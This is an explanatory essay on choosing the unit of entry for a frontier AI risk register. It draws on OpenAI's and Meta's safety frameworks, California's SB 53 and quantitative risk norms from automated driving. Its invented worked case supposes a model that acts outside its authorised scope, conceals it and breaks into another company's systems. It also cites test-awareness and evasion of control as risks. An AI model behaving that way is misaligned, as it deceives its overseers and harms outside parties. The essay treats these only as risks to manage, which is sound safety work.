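# Choosing the Unit of Entry in a Frontier AI Risk Register

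## What a risk register entry is and what it must do

A risk register is a list of the risks an organisation is managing. Each entry covers one risk and records who is responsible for it, how serious it is, what the organisation is doing about it and what the evidence shows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that registers are common in many industries, including cybersecurity. Some organisations use theirs to meet regulatory requirements.

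For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, the practice is less settled. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that standards bodies wrote most AI-specific risk management standards with narrow systems in mind. One basic open question is the register's unit of entry, which is the kind of thing a single line stands for. A line could stand for a capability, which is something the model can do when someone makes it try, or for a type of harm, such as deaths. It could also stand for a threat scenario, which describes a path from an actor or a first event, through the model, to a harm. Or it could stand for a property of the model, meaning something it tends to do, whatever it is able to do.

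### The fields of an entry

A detailed proposal for a frontier AI register comes from Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which borrows heavily from aviation and nuclear power. They suggest that a developer could record the following "for each risk identified":

- The risk owner, an individual inside the company who answers for the management of the risk.
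- The risk level, given twice: inherent risk (before mitigations) and residual risk (after them), in both cases for the company's riskiest model.
- Key risk indicators (KRIs), which are measurable signals that stand in for the risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A capability threshold, the level of capability at which further mitigations become compulsory, is a threshold on an indicator of this kind.
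- The status of the mitigations, with key control indicators (KCIs) that measure how well they work. One example is the number of interactions per month in which users get the model past its safeguards.
- A mapping between the two sets of indicators, stating which control level the developer must reach at which risk level, and how much residual risk it then expects.
- An action plan with timelines, responsibilities and resources.

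Most of the reasoning is in the mapping between risk tolerance, risk indicator and level of control. A developer starts from a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. For a given tolerance and a given reading on the risk indicator, some minimum level of control keeps the risk acceptable, so fixing any two of the three determines the third. In an example that Campos and colleagues label fictional, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, must maintain "level 3" security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They concede that such quantitative links are still difficult to establish with current methods.

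The list does not define what counts as one "risk." The Cybench example could fit in at least three different rows of a register: one for hacking capability (the benchmark score), one for economic loss (the $500 million), or one for a scenario in which somebody steals the model and uses it. The word's meaning also varies elsewhere in the paper. Campos and colleagues write of risk domains, with casualty thresholds for biology and economic ones for cyber, and of a risk "budget" that a developer can divide among capabilities. They also attach a tolerance to a scenario, of no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure. This variation is not an error in a paper about the process of risk management, but a developer filling in the form would have to decide for itself what a row is.

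Cybersecurity teams have firmer guidance. The register template in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a "Risk Description" field for a scenario, so anyone who adopts the template in effect uses the scenario as the unit of entry. NIST wants every description to include common elements, such as threats, assets, methods and impacts. A separate "Risk Category" field lets people group the entries by theme.

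Without such a field, people tend to choose a unit by default. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies partly on whether they define indicator thresholds "for all risks". The accompanying interpretation requires at least one indicator for each risk *domain* and its tolerance. A domain such as cyber can contain a dozen scenarios, so on this reading a developer could satisfy the criterion with one indicator for the whole domain. That may be a reasonable standard for companies, but it makes the domain the unit, and the criterion comes with no argument for that choice.

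### From source to harm

The standard vocabulary of the field is ISO's *Risk management* (2022). India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), is identical. Neither defines "risk register". NIST quotes an ISO definition of the term as a "record of information about identified risks", but this does not specify what counts as a single risk. The vocabulary's definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" also helps little, because it is broad enough to include beneficial effects.

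Four narrower terms are more useful:

- A *risk source* is anything that, alone or with other things, can give rise to a risk.
- An *event* is an occurrence, or a change in a particular set of circumstances.
- A *consequence* is an outcome of an event that affects somebody's objectives. In a safety register the consequences of interest are harms.
- A *control* is a measure that maintains or modifies risk. The controls that matter here are mitigations, the ones that lower the probability or the severity of a harm.

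A risk source can lead to an event, and the event to a consequence. Controls can act at any point in this chain. In an example from NIST, construction work severs a fibre-optic cable that was not protected by conduit, the data centre loses its connection, and the enterprise can no longer use its financial systems. Digging near an unprotected cable is the source, the severed cable is the event, the loss of the financial systems is the consequence, and the conduit is the missing control. Someone keeping a register could record this as "unprotected cable", as "loss of financial systems", or as the whole sequence, and all three would be recognisable descriptions of the same risk.

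The units available for a frontier model likewise record different parts of the chain from cause to harm. Ziosi and colleagues, citing the European Commission, list the risk sources that regulators of frontier AI increasingly emphasise: capabilities, propensities, and affordances, which are what a model's setting lets it do, such as using tools or reaching a network. A capability entry therefore records the start of the chain, as does a property entry, which records a propensity. These are different kinds of source, since a model may be able to break into computers without tending to do so unasked, or may tend to try without being able to. A harm entry records the end of the chain. A scenario entry covers one route from start to end; ProtectUK, a British police site for security advice, describes a risk scenario as a sequence of events leading from an initial cause to an unwanted consequence.

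Some practitioners would rule out two of these units. UK Government guidance on project delivery separates cause, risk and impact, and states that causes "are not risks in themselves". Read literally, this would disqualify any entry that names only a capability or a property, which seems too strict. According to a note in the ISO vocabulary, people usually express a risk in terms of its sources, potential events, consequences and likelihood. An entry labelled with just one of these can serve as shorthand for the rest, as long as someone has worked out the rest.

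The links in the chain are also not always distinct, because under the ISO vocabulary an event can itself be a risk source. A security team treats the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief can use to run it elsewhere) as the event to prevent, while a colleague worried about what the thief does next treats the same theft as a source. Ziosi and colleagues remark that the boundaries between sources, events, controls and consequences "frequently overlap" in practice, and that most identification methods find several of them at once. The chain therefore does not determine the unit of entry, but it can be used to identify what an entry has left out.

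### What people need from an entry

Whatever an entry stands for, people have to be able to do certain things with it.

Each entry in a risk register has to be rated. In the ISO vocabulary, a level of risk combines consequences with their likelihood, so the rater needs an event that may or may not happen within a stated period and some idea of how bad it would be. A rater can assign a probability directly to "a cyberattack on a hospital this year", but "can write working exploits" is a fact about the model today, so the rater must first supply the events that might follow from it.

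Every entry must have an owner. ISO's risk owner has both "accountability and authority" to manage the risk, and authority is the harder requirement to meet. Suppose that an entry depends on a filter that the product team runs, the security of the servers and the supervision of internal research tools. Its owner could be accountable for all three but able to change only one.

An entry must be something that mitigations can attach to. The ISO vocabulary lists several ways of treating a risk, including removing its source, changing its likelihood and changing its consequences. These act at different points on the chain from source to consequence. Bengio and colleagues describe the bowtie method, which diagrams where controls can be added around a risk event and separates proactive measures from reactive ones. An entry that covers only one end of the chain gives less guidance about where a measure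 belongs. That guidance matters more for frontier AI than for older technologies, because the evidence that the controls work is thin. Ziosi and colleagues call it "severely limited", since many of the controls are new and some have no sustained record in real use. Readers need to see which doubtful measures a residual risk figure depends on.

An entry must name something that test results can bear on, so that evidence can collect under it. Ziosi and colleagues also want the register to document the scope, assumptions and methods used to identify the risks, and the changes between versions. NIST would keep much of this in a separate "risk detail record", so that the register stays short enough to read.

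Finally, someone higher up has to combine the entries. NIST describes registers for single systems passing up to the organisation and then to the enterprise, where staff aggregate, normalise and prioritise them for senior executives. It also admits that methods for aggregating cybersecurity risks are often ad hoc. Combining entries is easiest when they are disjoint, with no event belonging to more than one.

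These requirements conflict, and no field in the form resolves the conflict. An entry narrow enough for one manager to control may be too small to mean much to a board, but a broader entry may have no natural owner.

### The worked case

The following case is invented, including every number in it.

A developer offers a model to the public through an online service. It also runs the model internally as an agent, which means that the model carries out long tasks with tools on the developer's own systems. The model can find flaws in software and exploit them. In tests it sometimes acts outside its authorised scope and conceals that it has done so. The developer's staff have identified three scenarios and estimated a probability for each in the coming year:

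- **Hospital (3%).** A criminal group uses the public service to attack a hospital. People die, and there is economic loss.
- **Power grid (1%).** A state steals the model's weights and uses the model to attack a power grid. Here too there are deaths and economic loss.
- **Outside company (2%).** The developer's own agent breaks into the systems of another company. The result is economic loss only.

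The three scenarios are independent, so whether one happens doesn't affect the chance of the others. The chance that at least one happens in a year is therefore 1 − (0.97 × 0.99 × 0.98), or about 5.9%, however the register is laid out. Real scenarios would rarely be independent, since a jump in the model's hacking skill could raise all three probabilities together. The case also rates entries by probability alone, leaving out the number of deaths and the amount of money lost.

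Four mitigations are in place. A request classifier blocks requests to the public service that look like preparation for an attack. Account screening checks who the users are. Weight security protects the model's files from theft. Monitoring of internal agents covers what the model does on the developer's own systems. The percentages are estimates of residual risk with the current versions of these measures, so improving the measures could lower the percentages.

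The developer's tolerance is 4% a year for any one entry. Campos and colleagues treat tolerance as an aggregate, which a developer may divide up. The invented developer's rule is cruder, but it makes the effect of the choice of unit easy to see, because the same limit applies to every entry whatever the entry represents.

Recorded in each of the four ways, the case gives these entries:

| Unit of entry | Entry | Scenarios it covers |
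|---|---|---|
| Capability | Finds and exploits software flaws | Hospital, power grid, outside company |
| Harm type | Deaths | Hospital, power grid |
| Harm type | Economic loss | Hospital, power grid, outside company |
| Threat scenario | Criminal group attacks a hospital through the public service | Hospital |
| Threat scenario | State steals the weights and attacks a power grid | Power grid |
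| Threat scenario | Developer's own agent breaks into an outside company | Outside company |
| Property | Acts outside its authorised scope and conceals it | Outside company |

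## Entries defined by a dangerous capability

Frontier developers' published safety policies mostly use a dangerous capability as their unit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, counted three companies with such policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By June 2025 more than a dozen firms had published frameworks, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. These documents typically give each dangerous capability a description, a test and a set of safeguards, which is much of what a register entry needs, although they are not registers themselves.

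To fill in an entry of this kind, the developer names a domain, such as cybersecurity, and describes a capability threshold at which severe harm would become noticeably more likely. It then tests the model and, if the model reaches the threshold, applies the mitigations it chose for that threshold in advance. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure and considers it particularly useful for risks that have not materialised yet, because a developer can commit to a response before it has a dangerous model.

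### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the steps in detail. OpenAI calls its domains Tracked Categories, and there are three of them: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and AI self-improvement, which means the ability to speed up AI research. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

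- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** A plausible threat model ends in severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with tools that predate frontier AI (OpenAI gives 2021 as an example of a cut-off).
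- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The Frontier Model Forum lists four features of risks that suit such frameworks. They closely match OpenAI's criteria, except that none corresponds to "measurable". That criterion makes sense because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. But it can also keep a dangerous capability off the main list because there is no good test for it. OpenAI keeps some of these capabilities on a second list, its Research Categories.

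Each Tracked Category has two thresholds. A High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In outline, the thresholds are:

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full production cycle of a threat without human intervention |
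| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a sustained fivefold speed-up over 2024 |

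The tests are meant to approximate what a determined adversary could get out of the model. Testers therefore use its most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may find a better scaffold later.

OpenAI runs automated tests first. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance at which the model may have reached the capability in question. Slower studies, such as attempts by human experts or laboratory trials, can then check whether the automated scores reflect the model's real capability. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, judges all the evidence together and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, so a test score cannot settle the status of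 an entry without human judgement.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and security controls while it develops one. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The group also receives a report that identifies how severe harm could arise in the particular deployment and assesses the residual risk. By this stage, an entry that began with a capability contains something very close to a list of threat scenarios.

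Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks cover many of the same capabilities. A Frontier Model Forum survey that included both frameworks found that every member's framework covered at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. Developers can still group these capabilities differently. The Forum puts rapid self-improvement under autonomous behaviour, along with models that act against human intentions, whereas OpenAI gives self-improvement its own category.

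### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an upcoming model, Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first that the company had placed at that level.

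A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. It can produce, with no human involved, working exploits of every severity for zero-day flaws (those the software's makers don't know about) in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Or it can devise and carry out new strategies for whole attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

As evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can develop exploits for known flaws. In case the test material had appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this set, Astra ran code of its choice much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model at the High level, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments,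 Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped from a hardened browser as soon as the browser opened a prepared file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system.

This is strong evidence that Astra has the kind of capability the threshold describes, but weaker evidence that the capability is as broad as the wording requires. The published examples cover only browsers and an operating system, so OpenAI had to judge that success on these indicated success on "many" critical systems. OpenAI also does not state which of the two conditions Astra met, although its plain-language summary resembles the condition about zero-day exploits. Given the stakes, OpenAI was sensible to assign the higher level despite the doubt. A register should still record that this was a judgement, because the next model may be harder to classify.

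OpenAI made that judgement under version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025, in which it said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached a Critical level. That version calls for a halt to further development at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections, then judged them sufficient for release.

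The revision was already under discussion by then. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, promised to "evolve" the framework and called for an approach that also went beyond it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the rewrite as under way. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported work on a framework for safety cases (structured arguments about risk) that would cover training runs. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. But OpenAI does not appear to have issued a third version of the Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026, so Version 2 remains the one to use. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its "foundation" in May, when it published a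 separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements.

### Where one capability ends and the next begins

Dangerous capabilities overlap. Until 2025 OpenAI had a single category called Model Autonomy, which it then split into three: self-improvement, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without direction, and the ability to survive and replicate. Only self-improvement became a Tracked Category. OpenAI said it separated self-improvement because it presents a distinct risk and needs different tests. Those are good practical reasons to split an entry, but they don't make the underlying skills distinct.

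Autonomy still matters in all three Tracked Categories. The Critical thresholds for cyber and biological capability can depend on what a model does without human intervention, and the threshold for self-improvement describes research that needs no humans. If a new training method made a model much better at working alone for days, it could push all three entries towards Critical at once, but the common cause would not appear in any of them. Coding skill has a similar effect. An automated research engineer would need much the same coding skills as a model that writes exploits, and OpenAI reported advances in "agentic coding and cybersecurity" together when it first warned about Astra.

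A register can keep entries from overlapping by writing an exclusion into a definition. OpenAI defines autonomous replication as covering only severe harm that a model causes without using capabilities from the Tracked Categories. This should prevent double counting, but it could also exclude the most obvious example of replication. A model that spread to other people's servers would quite possibly do so by hacking, and the event would then belong under cybersecurity.

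Merging entries also has a drawback. OpenAI keeps biology and chemistry in one category and uses biological tests as the indicators for both, because biological threats could be more severe. This is a defensible use of limited testing time, but a model that is unusually good at chemistry and mediocre at biology could look safer than it is.

These boundaries determine which safeguards a model needs. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. Under the High guidelines, a model that crossed the threshold for AI research would need extra security controls, while one that crossed the threshold for cybersecurity would also need safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use. An AI research agent with broad access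 to a company's systems seems to need those safeguards just as much.

The worked case has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its single capability entry covers all three scenarios, but the break-in at the outside company also depends on the model's ability to work unattended for a long time. The developer could add an entry for that ability, but would then have to decide which entry the break-in belonged to.

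### A line across a gradual change

A threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes or no, which is useful for making decisions but hides most of the variation on either side. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol was also High. A register that recorded only the level would have shown no change between the two, even though OpenAI reports that it strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch after February.

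OpenAI has also set thresholds that the framework does not contain. It said in August that its expanded monitoring applies to training and evaluations with tools for all models "of Sol capability or higher". This trigger is defined by a particular model and falls within the range that the framework treats as a single level. Adding a level to the framework would help only if the developer would do something different on reaching it. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they played no part in its operational work.

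Measurement is also least reliable near the line, where the decision is most sensitive. A small change in the test or the scaffold can alter the result, and a model can cross after release because users learn to get more out of it. To address this, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross, and in August it tightened controls on Astra on the basis of a "cannot rule out" finding. Acting early causes some delay to models that turn out to be below the line, which seems acceptable when the alternative is to find out too late.

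Saturated tests also cause trouble, because a score of 100% shows that a model's capability exceeds what the test can measure, but not by how much. A register can address this by recording the underlying results next to the level, with the date and the scaffold, so that readers can see changes between thresholds and know when a test has stopped being informative.

### The case for capability entries

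Despite these difficulties, a capability has a large advantage as a unit because developers can test for it before anyone gets hurt. A developer can check now whether its model writes working exploits, for example, without waiting for an attack on a hospital. Koessler and colleagues, who would like risk itself to play a larger part, accept that model evaluation results are significantly less uncertain than risk estimates. Risk is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to learn from and no one holds all the relevant knowledge. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points. A company can complete a capability entry mainly with information it is in a position to know.

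Capability entries can also cover attacks that nobody has thought of. Even if the developer in the worked case had never imagined an attack on a power grid, the entry for exploiting software flaws would still have prompted it to protect the model's weights.

The other argument for defining entries by capability is that developers have some control over capabilities. A developer decides what to train, whom to give access to and when to release, but has no say in how many criminal groups exist. Developers seldom want to remove the capability itself, though, because the same skill helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. OpenAI notes that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability. The owner of a capability entry therefore mostly controls access to the capability and the conditions of its use, and loses even that control if someone steals the weights.

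### Capability as a proxy for risk

Koessler and colleagues object that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. Harm also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how competent and willing they are, and how well prepared society is. Two developers could have equally capable models and face very different risks because only one offers its model to the public.

A *risk threshold*, also called a risk tolerance, limits the risk directly. One example is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Such rules are common in other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Because the same units can apply to biology and cybersecurity, a company can check that it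 is equally strict about both. If it instead sets capability thresholds separately, by judgement, it may accept far more risk in one domain than in another without anyone noticing.

Koessler and colleagues also found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. OpenAI's framework now includes an assessment of likelihood in the context of deployment, but its "plausible" criterion requires only that a causal pathway exist. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its main text quantifies the severity of harm but gives no acceptable probability, so it sets only half of a risk threshold.

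They propose that a company derive its capability thresholds from risk thresholds. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds risk models, which trace the pathways from a capability and other factors to harm. It uses these models to work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safety measures that would bring the risk back down. The company makes its everyday decisions with the capability threshold, which it can test.

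To illustrate the calculation with the worked case, suppose the developer's model scores 60% on a hacking test today, and the staff estimate what the three probabilities would be for weaker models under the same mitigations. These figures are also invented.

| Score on the hacking test | Hospital | Power grid | Outside company | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
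| 50% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| 60% (today) | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.9% |

With a tolerance of 4% a year for each entry, the developer would set its threshold at about 50%. Today's model scores above that, so the capability entry is over the limit and the developer has to improve its mitigations. If better account screening cut the hospital risk from 3% to 1%, the total would fall to just under 4%, and today's model would be acceptable with the same hacking score. The threshold therefore holds only for a particular set of mitigations and state of the world, and the developer has to recalculate it when either changes. OpenAI similarly allows itself to adjust its requirements if another company releases a comparably capable model without comparable safeguards, though only under certain conditions.

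The calculation is also sensitive to small errors. If the true hospital risk at a score of 50% were 3% instead of 2%, the total risk at that score would be 4.7% and the threshold would be too high. An error of one percentage point is small in this field. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that a company with a risk threshold has an incentive to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to inform, but not determine, their choice of capability thresholds, and continue to rely primarily on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

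OpenAI has since proposed an industry-wide measure that is further removed from harm. In November 2026 it called for common limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. One suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A general measure like this avoids arguments about where cybersecurity ends and AI research begins, but it does not indicate which harms a model makes more likely. Koessler and colleagues consider a similar measure, the amount of computing power used in training, a worse proxy for risk than capability and would use it only as an initial filter.

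Their compromise mostly works for a register, because the owner of an entry can use a test score threshold to decide when to act without anyone having to agree on the probability of an attack. But a developer that rates the risk level "High" still has to estimate the likely consequences.

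## Entries defined by a type of harm

A harm entry starts with an outcome the developer wants to avoid. The developer decides how much of it is tolerable over a stated period, then works back to everything that could cause it. In the worked case, the entry for deaths covers the attacks on the hospital and the power grid. The chance of at least one of these attacks in a year is 1 − (0.97 × 0.99), or about 3.97%, just within the developer's 4% limit. The entry for economic loss covers all three scenarios and is over the limit at 5.9%.

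### Meta's outcome-led framework

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is a frontier safety policy organised around outcomes. Version 2, dated April 2026, replaced the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Meta anchors on outcomes because it considers them more stable than any particular model's capabilities, which change as the technology advances. A register organised by outcome shouldn't need a new row whenever a model gains a new capability.

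Meta first names the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. It then looks for threat scenarios that may be sufficient to cause each one, and for the capabilities and propensities that would let a model play a part in them. Finally, it tests whether the model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning that it could be a material factor. Meta's four criteria for including an outcome closely match the ones OpenAI applies to capabilities, except that Meta has no separate "measurable" criterion.

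The framework covers eight outcomes in three domains. One from each domain shows how Meta works back:

| Outcome | A threat scenario | An enabling capability |
|---|---|---|
| Automated exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | AI cheaply finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find | Reliably finding and exploiting flaws in complex, real-world code |
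| Known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons spread to people of low or moderate skill | Small groups become able to complete complex laboratory work | Summarising technical information for non-experts |
| The developer loses the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment | The model's performance in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use | Recognising when a test is under way |

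Few of these are strictly harms. The three cyber outcomes all mention both casualties and financial loss and differ only in how the harm comes about, so a register organised purely by harm type would merge them. The biological and chemical outcomes cover the spread or development of a weapon but not its use. For loss of control, Meta chose failures of control mechanisms because it considers many of the eventual harms impossible to foresee and found that many routes to them involve the same few failures. That seems sensible, but it puts the entry in the middle of the chain from source to harm.

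Meta also doesn't say how much of any outcome is tolerable. It rates a model "high" if deploying it could substantially contribute to any of the scenarios, regardless of how likely anyone is to carry it out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes quantitative risk thresholds from outcome-based thresholds, which rely on threat scenarios. Meta calls its levels "risk thresholds", but by this distinction they are outcome-based. According to Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* (2026), Meta reported when it released Muse Spark in April 2026 that the model was within safe margins in every risk category it had evaluated, but readers can't derive the probability of any harm from that result.

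### Catastrophic risk in California law

State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), usually called SB 53, puts a number on the size of the harm. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

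- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Whether a harm meets the definition therefore depends on how it is caused as well as how large it is. Suppose the hospital attack in the worked case killed 60 people. If the criminals directed the model at every step, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, because the clause on expert assistance doesn't cover hacking and the clause on cyberattacks requires the absence of meaningful oversight. If they gave the model a target and left it to work alone, the attack would count. A register entry that copied only the figures from SB 53 would therefore cover a broader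 risk than the law does.

The figure of 50 was a political choice. An earlier version of the bill set it at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. No test of a model could show which number is right, because the question is how large a disaster must be to justify special rules, which is reasonable for a legislature to decide.

SB 53 requires large developers to define thresholds for assessing whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". It gives no maximum probability, and developers have to work out how a capability relates to 50 deaths.

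### The Quantitative Risk Norm

Researchers on automated driving have gone further and given each level of harm a permitted frequency. Carmakers normally begin a safety analysis by listing hazards and the driving situations in which they could cause an accident. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, argue that this doesn't work for a car that drives itself. The number of situations is virtually infinite, and the car's own decisions affect which ones it meets. They propose to start from the consequences instead:

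1. Divide the consequences into classes by severity, from frightening a pedestrian to killing one, and set a maximum frequency for each class.
2. Sort all possible incidents into types that are disjoint and leave nothing out.
3. Estimate what share of each type of incident ends in each class of consequence.
4. Give each type of incident its own maximum frequency, so that the contributions to every class add up to less than the limit for that class.

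In symbols, the last step requires that Σₖ f(j,k) < F(j) for every class j, where f(j,k) is the frequency with which incidents of type k lead to consequences of class j, and F(j) is the acceptable total frequency for that class.

In a hypothetical example from Warg and colleagues, 70% of collisions with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user at under 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. Collisions at between 10 and 70 km/h can also kill. The example gives no absolute frequencies, so the other figures in this table are invented to complete the calculation. All are per million hours of driving, and for simplicity only these two types of incident injure anyone.

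| | Collisions allowed | Light injury | Moderate injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 km/h | 8 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 10 to 70 km/h | 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Limit for the class | – | 10 | 3 | 0.2 |

This division fails because it allows 3.7 moderate injuries, and the limit is 3. The designers could lower the allowance for slower collisions from 8 to 5, which would reduce moderate injuries to 2.8. Or they could keep that allowance at 8 and lower the one for faster collisions from 2 to 0.9, which would reduce moderate injuries to just below 3. They can choose whichever is easier to build. The allowance for each type of incident then becomes a safety goal, such as fewer than 5 collisions at under 10 km/h per million hours.

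A way of dividing up the permitted harm can stay within the overall limits and still be unacceptable. Warg and colleagues give the example of a car that meets its overall limit for deaths, but where all the permitted deaths are of children, because children are harder to avoid hitting. A harm entry should therefore record who is harmed as well as how much harm there is.

In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) use the method to derive a requirement that engineers can check. Using Swedish accident data, they allow one collision with a pedestrian per 100,000 hours at an impact speed below 10 km/h, but only one per billion hours above 40 km/h. They then divide the average time between encounters with pedestrians by the permitted time between collisions to get the maximum probability of a collision per encounter.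 For a car driving at 50 km/h in a town, they assume an encounter every 1,000 hours, so the limit for impacts above 40 km/h is one in a million. For a highway at the same speed, they assume an encounter every million hours, so the limit is one in a thousand. The limit is a thousand times stricter in town because encounters are more frequent there, even though the permitted collision rate is the same.

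Other designers of automated vehicles budget risk by cause. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes reserving a fraction of the total acceptable risk for each hazard that needs mitigation.

### Setting a tolerance for each harm

The main advantage of a harm entry is that people outside the company can debate its limit. California legislators could argue about 50 or 100 casualties without knowing how a language model works, but they would have had much more trouble deciding whether a model should be allowed to score 50% or 60% on a hacking test. Governments already think about disasters in terms of harm, and the Frontier Model Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register as one of the frameworks governments use to define severe risks.

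Harm entries also let a developer set stricter limits for worse harms. The developer in the worked case applies a 4% limit to every entry, so deaths pass and economic loss fails. Suppose it instead tolerated a 1% chance a year of a fatal incident and a 10% chance a year of one that causes economic loss. Economic loss would then be well within its limit, while the chance of a fatal incident would be nearly four times its limit. This result is easier to defend, because few people would want the developer to address economic loss before deaths.

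The developer could then divide the 1% as Warg and colleagues divide theirs, with perhaps 0.7% for the hospital attack and 0.3% for the power grid. The teams responsible for the public service would have to bring their risk down from 3% to 0.7%, and the security team the risk from stolen weights down from 1% to 0.3%.

Warg and colleagues accept that explicit limits may seem controversial, because they in effect state how many people a carmaker may kill and injure per hour of operation. They reply that current standards already contain such limits implicitly, where weaknesses are harder to see. This is a good answer, but it doesn't settle who should choose the number. The patients in the hospital have no say in a limit that an AI developer sets for itself, and the developer profits from a looser one. There is a strong case for outsiders to set the limits on deaths, even if the developer decides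 how to divide them.

### From a harm to a test

In Warg and colleagues' example, the classes of harm are steps on one scale, and each collision counts towards only one. AI incidents often cause several kinds of harm at once. The hospital attack causes both deaths and economic loss, so it belongs under both entries, and anyone who added the two ratings would count it twice. If the entries have different owners, each owner may assume that the other is dealing with the attack.

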